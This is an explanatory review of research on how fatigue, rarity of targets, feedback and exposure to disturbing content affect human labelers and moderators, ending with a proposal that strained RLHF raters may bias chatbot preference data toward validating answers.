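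Hidden repeats can also show whether a labeler's judgments are shifting in one direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked examples of a writing habit as annoying or not, with 80 items shown twice. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like random inconsistency. Against these results, the Setswana students' 98% agreement within a minute seems very high for three independent judgments, although some sentiment labels may be easier.

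The second annotator marked 5.6% of one group of items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during the work is unlikely to have caused the increase. The annotator may have returned with a lower threshold for calling an item annoying, perhaps because the first batch had already been analyzed.

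Learning can also change how people label. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch. People's agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, but was higher than the agreement between different people (0.32 to 0.33).

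On the second pass, the labelers were faster (5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6) and more confident, but they also reported a higher workload, with more effort and frustration. The workload scores alone would suggest fatigue, while the speed and confidence would suggest learning. Markiewicz and colleagues favor learning, partly because the labelers' explanations became more detailed. A language model given 30 of the later examples also identified the techniques slightly better than one given the earlier examples.

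That last test is weaker than it seems because the researchers scored the model against labels the same people gave during the main phase, after a group session to clear up misunderstandings. The later examples may have matched those labels better because people had settled on a common interpretation, whether or not it was right.

Agreement between different labelers can also rise over a project. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people familiar with Myanmar's politics labeled 100 posts a day for four days, and agreement between partners rose from about 69% to 93%. They had only one remote training session beforehand, so some of the gain probably came from learning. But hate speech was rare in these posts, so two people could reach high agreement by labeling every post harmless.

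### Separating fatigue, boredom, drift and learning

If a project includes items with known answers, time pressure, pay and fatigue should produce different patterns of error on them. Drift here means a gradual or sudden change in a labeler's threshold.

| Cause | Effect on errors | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Discrimination falls late in a sitting | Rest |
| Boredom | Discrimination falls on repetitive material, and runs may lengthen | A change of task or a reason to try harder |
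| Drift | Misses and false alarms move in opposite directions | Clearer rules or feedback |
| Learning | Discrimination improves, mostly early on | Nothing, unless the labeler forgets |

Fatigue and boredom are the hardest causes to tell apart, and a break could relieve either. One test would be to wait until near the end of a session, then announce a bonus for accuracy. A bored labeler should improve quickly, while a tired one may be unable to. Several causes can also act at once. Someone who learns the rules over the first month but tires every afternoon might have the same average accuracy throughout.

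Each labeler should see the items in a different random order, so that difficult items don't come at the same point for everyone. Items with known answers and hidden repeats should appear throughout every sitting. Repeats alone can't separate fatigue from learning, because a labeler who has learned to correct early mistakes will also disagree with their earlier labels. The known items also need to include borderline cases, because even an exhausted worker would probably get obvious ones right, such as the picture Hata and colleagues used of a woman in a white dress described as a tall sailboat.

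Abdulmumin and colleagues released their timestamps, so other researchers could check whether runs grew longer within each sitting, as expected if the labelers were tiring, or only from one batch to the next. They could also measure how much of the decline in agreement remains after excluding the 901 tweets that all three students labeled within a minute. Testing whether the labels became less accurate would require new Setswana speakers to relabel samples from the first and last batches, mixed together and with ample time.

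## Long sessions searching for rare targets

The tweets in the last section included many examples of each main category. Harmful items are much rarer in most moderation queues, and someone who rates a well-behaved chatbot may go a long time without seeing an unacceptable answer. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch or search for rare targets, mostly using radar signals, X-ray images and simple shapes.

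### The vigilance decrement

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces this research to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. He reported in 1948 that detection dropped after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline with time on task the vigilance decrement.

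Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews later research.

A watcher who reports fewer targets may have become worse at recognizing them (a lower d') or may want more evidence before reporting one (a higher c). Two experiments published in 1963 had conflicting results on this question. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Hits and false alarms both fell over time while discrimination held steady, so their threshold for reporting a target had become stricter. Later reviews also differed. Swets concluded in the 1970s that a stricter threshold almost always explains at least part of the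 decline. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that discrimination fell in most of them.

Some of those losses may be artifacts, because watchers rarely raise false alarms. If a watcher's d' stays at 3 while the threshold c rises from 1 to 1.5, the hit rate falls from 69% to 50% and the true false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. With only 100 non-targets in each half of the session, the researcher may well count no false alarms in either half. Researchers usually replace the zero with half a false alarm, which makes d' appear to drop from 3.1 to 2.6 although only the threshold moved.

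Thomson and colleagues (2016) tested this with words, so their task was unusually close to text labeling. People looked for names of four-legged animals among everyday objects, and one group's list also included some animals without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to only the targets and these near misses, they found a change in threshold with no change in discrimination. Klein and Feltmate accept that false alarms near zero can create an apparent loss of discrimination, but think this doesn't justify concluding that discrimination never declines. They also point out that people who look away or daydream miss targets without any change in their threshold.

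A stricter threshold may come from learning rather than tiredness. People often start out expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation. A labeler who adjusted in this way would still miss more targets.

### Misses when targets are rare

Even without a long session, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect is easy to overlook in a count of errors, because 1,000 displays would produce about 35 misses in the first case and only 3 in the second.

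Wolfe and colleagues followed this up in 2007 with simulated airport X-rays, in which people looked for guns and knives. Misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) summarize the main cause as a stricter threshold, which made people less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce.

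The threshold doesn't explain every miss. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that people also give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything. A labeler who skims the first few messages of a long conversation would make the same kind of error. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead attributes much of the effect to wandering attention, which slowed people's searches.

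How much a second opinion helps depends on why the labeler missed the target. In *Errors in visual search*, misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, while people were more likely to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. A majority vote should therefore correct more misses of obvious targets than of faint ones.

As the earlier example of an accuracy bonus showed, a strict threshold maximizes overall accuracy when targets are rare. It may be a poor choice if misses do more harm than false alarms. If a share π of items is harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

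c = ln((1 − π)/(πλ))/d'

With a d' of 2 and 2% harmful items, this threshold misses 83% of the harmful items when both errors count equally, and 42% when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applies the same formula for weighting errors to automated moderators. One small model scored best when at most 5% of content was harmful, but models that missed less did better when misses were weighted heavily. This result can help in choosing a program, but it isn't evidence of how people behave when harmful items become rare.

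### When rarity widens the category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite shift. In their first study, 21 Harvard students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. Students who saw blue dots become rare began to accept as blue some purplish dots they had earlier rejected, while the judgments of students for whom blue dots stayed common did not change. Levari and colleagues called this widening prevalence-induced concept change.

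In further studies with dots, the effect persisted even when researchers warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for following that instruction. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

Two other studies came closer to content labeling. In one, people judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces looked threatening. They began to count more neutral-looking faces as threats once threatening ones became rare. In the other, people acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed experiments. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

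A labeler who reacted this way would raise more false alarms and miss fewer targets. But the faces and proposals had no true answer beyond other people's ratings, so the studies show that the standard moved, not whether the earlier or later one was better.

### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu and colleagues, who include both Levari and Wolfe, tested whether feedback could explain the contradiction. In many search experiments, people learn after each answer whether it was right, but Levari's participants did not. Lyu and colleagues had people judge blue and purple dots with and without feedback, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. People became stricter about what counted as blue with feedback and looser without it. Their ability to tell the colors apart barely changed in either case, and a second experiment with bumpy and rounded shapes gave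 similar results.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because non-targets are so common, and correct for that, while people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no". They may suspect that they have become too strict and start to say "yes" more often.

These experiments produced both shifts with single items, so the difference between searching a cluttered image and judging a single item cannot fully explain the shifts. Feedback doesn't fully explain them either, because people who judged the shapes with feedback first did not become looser when it stopped, and fingerprint examiners in another study showed no shift without feedback.

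Labelers usually get partial feedback, which these experiments did not test. A moderator may hear about an audited sample or a successful appeal. Since appeals mostly expose false alarms, hearing about them could make moderators less willing to flag content.

The direction of the shift also matters to a developer that uses raters to measure progress. Suppose retraining a model cuts its unacceptable answers from 50% to 10%. The table shows what a rater with a d' of 2 would then report for 1,000 answers, 100 of them unacceptable. The shift sizes are only illustrative.

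| Rater's threshold | c | Unacceptable answers missed | False alarms | Answers marked unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 16 | 143 | 227 |
| Looser, as without feedback | −0.3 | 10 | 218 | 308 |
| Stricter, as with feedback | 0.3 | 24 | 87 | 163 |

All three raters overstate the number of remaining failures, because acceptable answers now far outnumber unacceptable ones. The looser rater hides much of the improvement. The stricter rater gives the most accurate total but misses more unacceptable answers than the other two, and the developer needs those answers for the next round of training.

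### Over a million mammograms

The largest field test comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two specialists read each woman's mammograms and about 1% of the women have cancer. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues reasoned that if both readers go through a batch in the same order and tire toward the end, they will miss cancers in the same women. If the second reader starts from the other end, at least one of them should be fresh for each case.

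The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centers and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch, typically about 35 women, to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point gain that earlier records had suggested. Disagreements between readers did not increase either, as they should have if opposite orders had the expected effect.

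Individual readers found about as many cancers at the 40th case in a batch as at the first, but the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% by the 40th case. Most recalled women do not have cancer, so readers were raising fewer false alarms.

Batches of 40 take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the 2016 trial could have missed a slower decline. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalyzed the data for readers who read up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which takes most of them over two hours. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a negative reading. Detection did not fall significantly. After adjustment for age and earlier screening, recalls fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The pattern appeared in both reading orders, so easier cases at the end of a batch cannot explain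 it.

This result is weaker evidence against a decline than it first appears. The estimated odds of detecting cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional cases, with a 95% interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small but significant fall of 5% over the first 100 cases, and 19% fewer false alarms.

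A stricter threshold could produce both results. Suppose a reader starts the day catching 80% of cancers and recalling 4.7% of healthy women. If the recall rate for healthy women then falls to 3.5%, roughly the drop in the English data, and only the threshold has changed, the reader will still catch 76% of cancers. False alarms fall by a quarter and detected cancers by one in twenty, a loss that would be hard to detect even in a study this large. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favor a shift in threshold over a loss of vigilance.

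The researchers give several reasons why the mammogram readers held up better than Mackworth's observers. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, while the observers had only a moment to see the clock hand jump. Readers also set their own pace and breaks, and know that a real patient depends on them. They are specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year. They start by recalling women with even minimal signs of cancer, so if they become somewhat stricter, they mostly spare healthy women an unnecessary recall.

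Letting people choose their own breaks may also hide fatigue, as it may have among the long-serving Mechanical Turk workers. The reanalysis compared sessions of similar length, but it does not show how the readers would have performed if they had been made to continue.

### From images to text

A post or chatbot answer stays on the screen, as a mammogram does, unlike the brief signals on Mackworth's clock. Mackworth's half-hour limit therefore has little direct bearing on labelers who read at their own pace. It is more relevant to moderators of live video or audio, where a threat may last a second.

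The mammogram screening result depends on conditions that many labelers lack. Moderators in India described a quota that leaves 19 seconds per item, about half the 36 seconds a typical mammogram reading takes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study of 22 airport baggage screeners. Screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes, but detection declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate. Labelers also often work alone on an item, whereas a mammogram has two readers and a recall by either sends the case to further review.

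It is harder to predict whether harm labels will shift toward misses or false alarms. Whether a gun or cancer is present has a definite answer, but the boundary of "hateful" or "unethical" can move. It widened for Levari's ethics reviewers as unethical proposals became rarer during the task. This may not happen to a moderator whose queue always contains 2% harmful posts, because the rate doesn't change.

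No study of human moderators or raters up to October 2026 appears to have varied how rare harmful items are or how long people work, though a short search could have missed one. The closest is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that were easy to overlook. Participants often missed the less obvious defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, or misread evidence that did, so vigilance alone would not have fixed this.

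Employers could counter the prevalence effect by adding harmful items with known answers to the queue and telling labelers at once whether they caught them. Lyu and colleagues propose something similar for medical images, although they note that nobody knows how intermittent feedback affects the threshold. In a queue of 1,000 posts with 10 harmful ones, 50 added items would raise the harmful share from 1% to 5.7% and add 5% to the work. Paying more for some targets may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones. Employers would also need to count false alarms, because in another experiment that Lyu and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated people's misses led them to find more targets but also raise more false alarms.

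## Repeated exposure to disturbing text and images

Labelers' exposure to harmful material ranges from rare to almost constant. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages, some with graphic descriptions of sexual abuse, torture or suicide, to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. OpenAI wanted labeled examples for a toxicity filter, which it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) investigated the project for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

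### Labeling for OpenAI in Nairobi

About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The workers' accounts of the job differ from Sama's on nearly every point that could affect the labels.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
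| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 240 words a minute, a 500-word passage takes just over two minutes to read. A labeler with a quota of 250 such passages would have about two minutes and ten seconds for each, so reading alone would fill almost the whole shift. With a quota of 70, the labeler would have nearly eight minutes for each.

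OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, team leaders and quality checks. Most labelers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. A junior labeler who exceeded every target earned at most $1.44 an hour instead of $1.32, so the commission gave them little reason to rush. The general pressure to produce may have mattered more, since workers said it kept them from attending counseling.

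OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that Sama would limit exposure to explicit content and let workers opt out without penalty.

Sama's project for OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022, Sama started a separate pilot for OpenAI that involved collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal in the United States. Sama said it canceled all its work for OpenAI after receiving instructions that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never meant to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Four Sama employees said their managers also cited a TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

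Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. When Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to such content, they replied that the work let them provide for their families. People in that position may well keep labeling even when they are too distressed to do it properly.

One labeler had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of abuse. He said that by Friday, a week of such passages had left him disturbed. Sama could have checked whether Friday's labels were worse than Monday's, but Perrigo reports no accuracy figures. The documents show that one labeler asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which a victim's consent became ambiguous, a question that a rested labeler would have needed answered just as much. They record no answer.

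### Going numb

In 2026, The Guardian interviewed women in India who review abusive images and videos to train AI systems, according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*. Monsumi Murmu, 26, watches at least 800 items a day for about 20,000 rupees a month. For the first few months she could not sleep. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said, though she still has nights when the dreams return.

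Raina Singh began by checking text messages for scams. After six months, her employer moved her without notice to a project that involved child sexual abuse material, and later to one on pornography. A year after she left, the thought of sex still made her nauseous. Of eight Indian labeling and moderation companies that The Guardian contacted, only two said they offered psychological support.

Neither woman says that her labels changed. A labeler who feels blank may let a borderline video pass because it seems mild. But they may also be able to look at it long enough to judge it properly, whereas a new labeler would turn away.

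### How many moderators are distressed

The harm this work does to many people is well documented. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators employed by international contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America, and a smaller group in the United States. About 26% of both groups scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% scored above the cutoff for probable depression.

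These are questionnaire scores rather than diagnoses, but trained interviewers also assessed the US group. They rated its PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those of data labelers and technical support workers who did not expect to handle much graphic content. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

The US study had only 45 participants, and its percentages fit a group of 19 moderators (5 of 19 is 26.3%, and 8 of 19 is 42.1%). If so, the true share of such moderators with probable PTSD could be from about 9% to 51%. The international figure is more precise, but Gauthier and colleagues recruited by email, and distressed moderators may have been more or less likely than others to reply.

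In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) had a better response rate, surveying 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Of these, 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress and 34% had scores associated with clinical depression, compared with 35% and 48% in an earlier anonymous online survey. Moderators who saw distressing content every day reported more distress and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms caused by other people's suffering) than those who saw it less often.

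Moderators' mental health does not steadily decline in every study. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, which offered them a resilience program. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly. All the researchers worked for TaskUs, and the study had no comparison group without the program.

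Only 131 of the 311 completed the last survey. The published averages imply that the other 180 had started with somewhat more stress (about 21.8, against 20.2). Some of them had not worked there long enough for a third survey, but others may have quit. A study of labels would have the same problem. If the most distressed labelers leave, those who remain could look unaffected by exposure even if it had impaired the judgment of many who left.

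None of these studies reports how accurately the moderators labeled. Even a large effect on the accuracy of distressed moderators could be hard to see in a team's average. If 26% of a team had probable PTSD and missed 31% of harmful items, while the rest missed 16%, the team as a whole would miss 20%.

### Evidence for desensitization

The most relevant experiment on desensitization used hate speech, but its participants were not labelers. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, report two surveys in Poland, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76 people. In the first survey, people rated six examples of verbal violence on a seven-point scale from "not at all offensive" to "strongly offensive", according to The Journalist's Resource. Those who encountered hate speech more often found the examples less offensive.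 But people who are less bothered by hate speech may also do less to avoid it, so the survey can't show whether the exposure or the lower sensitivity came first.

In one experiment, students read five pages from online forums, supposedly to assess the page design, according to International Business Times. Those whose pages contained hate speech were afterward less sensitive to it and more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. However, with 76 people in two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. It also tested a single sitting rather than months of work.

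A labeler who finds a post less offensive may still give it the same label. Suppose a labeler marks a post as hate speech when they rate its offensiveness above 4 on the seven-point scale, and exposure lowers every rating by one point. An obvious slur drops from 6.5 to 5.5 and keeps its label, but a sarcastic remark drops from 4.5 to 3.5 and is now labeled acceptable. Desensitization would therefore cause errors mostly on borderline posts.

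Exposure may also change what people consider normal. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020) found that frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who got their news from traditional media did. This could matter when instructions ask labelers whether a post would offend a reasonable person. The survey had two waves six months apart, but it measured these views only in the second, so it cannot show that they changed.

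A brain-imaging study by Pluta and colleagues links exposure to hate speech with weaker responses to other people's pain. Its participants were few, young and similar in education and political views (PsyPost, 2023). Weaker empathy might make a labeler more lenient, but a labeler can use a written rule to recognize a threat without feeling much for its target.

### Seeing the same item again

Moderators see popular images and posts many times, and people judge a wrongdoing less harshly when it is familiar. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found this in seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who read the same description of a bad deed more than once. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested it in daily life by sending headlines about corporate wrongdoing to the phones of 607 people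 in the United States. After 15 days, people rated these wrongdoings as less unethical than new ones.

Vanderbilt University (2023) reports that each repetition had a smaller effect than the one before. If the same holds for labeling, most of the shift would happen over a moderator's first few viewings of a video, and the hundredth would add little. Pillai had tested only text and wanted to study images and video next, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical*.

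These experiments also complicate the use of hidden repeats to detect drift, because a post may look milder to a labeler who has seen it before, even if their judgment of new posts has not changed. To detect desensitization to a whole category, the firm would need new posts of similar severity at each stage, along with labels for those posts from people who had not done the same work.

No published study appears to have compared the same moderators' labels before and after months of exposure. A company may have run one internally, since Spence and DeMarco note that much research on moderators stays private.

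### The opposite shift

Repeated exposure could numb people to harm or make them quicker to see it. *HateBuffer* (2025) names both gradual numbing and a stronger reaction to stressful material as possible effects. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) lists numbing, avoidance and changed beliefs about personal safety as possible symptoms. It relies partly on research into emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers, because few studies have followed moderators over time.

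A labeler who has come to see the world as dangerous might read an ambiguous joke as a threat. The secondary trauma scale that Spence and DeMarco used covers this kind of belief, with an item on whether most people are untrustworthy. But it gives only a total score, and nobody has shown that people with higher scores raise more false alarms. Avoidance could cause both false alarms and missed violations if a labeler looks away before seeing the detail that decides the case.

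Exposure could numb some members of a team and make others more watchful. Suppose everyone starts with a discrimination of 2 and a neutral threshold, missing 16% of harmful items and wrongly flagging 16% of acceptable ones. Exposure then raises the threshold by 0.5 for half the team and lowers it by 0.5 for the other half. The numbed half now misses 31% of harmful items and wrongly flags 7% of acceptable ones, while the watchful half misses 7% and wrongly flags 31%. Both error rates average 19% across the team, so an employer would see slightly more errors and no lean in either direction, even though the decision on a given post would depend heavily on who reviewed it.

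The same person's labeling could also shift in opposite directions for different types of content. Singh's lasting aversion to sex might make someone stricter about ordinary sexual content, while Murmu's numbness might make someone more lenient about violence. These effects on labels are speculation based on accounts of feelings, but because they are possible, a study should measure each type of content separately.

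### Strained raters and chatbot preferences

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the concern from harmful posts to chatbot training. They propose that long periods of stressful or distressing work change which of two answers a rater prefers, and that a chatbot trained on those preferences learns the change. They define three terms:

- A rater state shift is a systematic and lasting change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control, caused by working conditions and wider pressures.
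- A rater state confound occurs when the recorded preference reflects that state instead of a stable judgment of the answers.
- Correlated rater state bias arises when raters who share working conditions are affected together.

Distress could affect preference data in two ways. Workers might move between moderation and preference rating and carry the strain with them. Preference rating can also be disturbing, because some prompts concern abuse, self-harm or violence. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes similar exposure among people who deliberately provoke harmful outputs from AI models.

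Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk start from the usual reward-model formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, but let the scores depend on the rater's state s:

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The developer doesn't know the state behind each label. If strained raters supply a share f of the labels, the reward model sees only the mixture:

p = (1 − f) × p(rested) + f × p(strained)

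The reward model then fits a single score difference, ln(p/(1 − p)), to this mixture.

For example, suppose that rested raters prefer the safe answer to the unsafe one 60% of the time, strained raters prefer it 35% of the time, and 40% of the labels come from strained raters. The combined labels then favor the safe answer 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.50 of the time. A reward model trained only on rested raters' labels would learn a reward gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, in favor of the safe answer. Trained on the combined labels, it would learn a gap of ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 and score the two answers equally, although rested raters tend to prefer the safe answer and strained raters the unsafe one.

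Strain could also just make people careless. If the strained raters chose at random, the safe answer would win 56% of the comparisons and the gap would be 0.24. Carelessness can shrink the gap, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that distress changed anyone's preferences. But carelessness can't reverse the gap, while a shift toward the unsafe answer can.

### How training can enlarge the shift

When developers train the language model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, training ideally multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. A weak penalty can therefore turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior.

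The table continues the example for a starting model that gives each of the two answers half the time and is trained with a λ of 0.1.

| Share of labels from strained raters | Safe answer preferred | Reward gap | Safe answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 20% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

With 10% of labels from strained raters, the trained model still gives the safe answer 95% of the time. The damage grows quickly as the raters approach an even split, so borderline cases are the most affected, as they are with desensitization. On an obvious case, where 95% of rested raters and 85% of strained ones prefer the safe answer, a 40% share of strained labels would leave the overall preference at 91%, and the trained model would still almost always give the safe answer.

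Real training is more complicated because a reward model has to fit many comparisons at once, training stops short of the ideal result, and developers add other safety measures afterward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that later stages could weaken or override the shift, and that nobody has measured its size in a real system.

### A thousand labels worth about twenty

Raters who work for the same firm, on the same schedule and with the same material may move together. Their labels then contain less independent information than the number of labels suggests. The standard correction for a group of n raters who give one label each is to divide the number of labels by:

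1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between labels within the group. With 1,000 raters in one group and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 50.95, so 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The 95% margin of error around a preference of 50% grows from 3 percentage points to 22. A developer could not tell from these labels whether raters in general would prefer the safe answer 50% or 60% of the time.

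Adding more raters from the same group would hardly help, because the effective number of independent labels cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Spreading the work across several firms would help more. With the same correlation within each firm and none between firms, 1,000 raters split evenly among five firms are worth about 91 independent labels, and 1,000 split among 20 firms are worth about 290.

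The correlation does not cause the shift toward the unsafe answer. In the example, the mixture is 50% even if all raters decide independently, and collecting more labels would not change it. If strain affects raters everywhere, using more firms won't remove the shift either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also stress that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. Some of it would probably come from shared training or culture rather than strain.

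### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters prefer answers that comfort the user at once, validate whatever the user feels, mirror the user's emotions and put off practical advice, a pattern they call "survival level emotional authenticity". They do not predict that strained raters prefer unsafe answers. They make five predictions about the pattern, and each predicted result could also have an ordinary explanation.

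| Prediction | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | The tasks or instructions changed over the same period |
| Chatbots show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on factual questions | Good chatbots should comfort grieving people more than people who ask for a fact |
| Chatbots trained by raters in different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Companies design different personalities |
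| Affected chatbots validate much more than they redirect people to advice or help | Developers want to avoid sounding clinical |
| On unclear cases, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots offer support instead of a standard refusal | Companies have different safety policies |

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires data that AI developers keep private. The proposal compares its predictions with what would be expected from a chatbot that has become equally warm on every topic. That is a weak alternative, because hardly anyone would design a chatbot to respond to a tax question and a bereavement in the same tone.

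The expected direction of the bias is also uncertain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that distressed raters will prefer warm answers, based on research showing that people use their feelings as information when making judgments, and on attachment theory, in which distressed people seek closeness. But if the work numbs raters, as Murmu describes, they might find emotional answers irritating and prefer short, practical ones. Evidence of this would contradict the first prediction but still show that strain biases preferences.

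### What the audit can detect

The proposed audit tests chatbots' answers for the pattern. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Each chatbot answers every prompt at least five times, both with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Software then measures features such as how early the first validating sentence comes, how often the chatbot hedges, and how often it refuses.

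One measure adds one to the number of validating sentences and one to the number of redirecting sentences, then divides the first total by the second. An answer with four sentences that validate the user and one that suggests help scores 5/2, or 2.5, while an answer with two of each scores 1. For the prompts on trauma and loneliness, the audit also collects people's replies from support forums to check how much validation those topics warrant.

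Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with three versions of Tulu 3, a small open model, from successive stages of training. They would count the pilot as a success if the measurements were reliable, occurred together as predicted, and differed between emotional and neutral prompts by an amount that varied across versions.

The pilot could show whether a style passes from one model to another through preference labels, but not whether the style began with strained workers. In the new comparisons for Tulu 3's preference training, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between the answers, so there were no human raters at that stage to become tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot tests only the measuring instrument, and that they have no direct evidence that preference raters changed in the way they propose or that such a change reached any particular model. They base their case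 on documented conditions in moderation and similar work.

### Testing the raters

The proposal suggests that a developer with rater-level records could check whether a rater's preferences drift within a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. Drift after exposure would support it, though a change in the mix of tasks could still be the cause.

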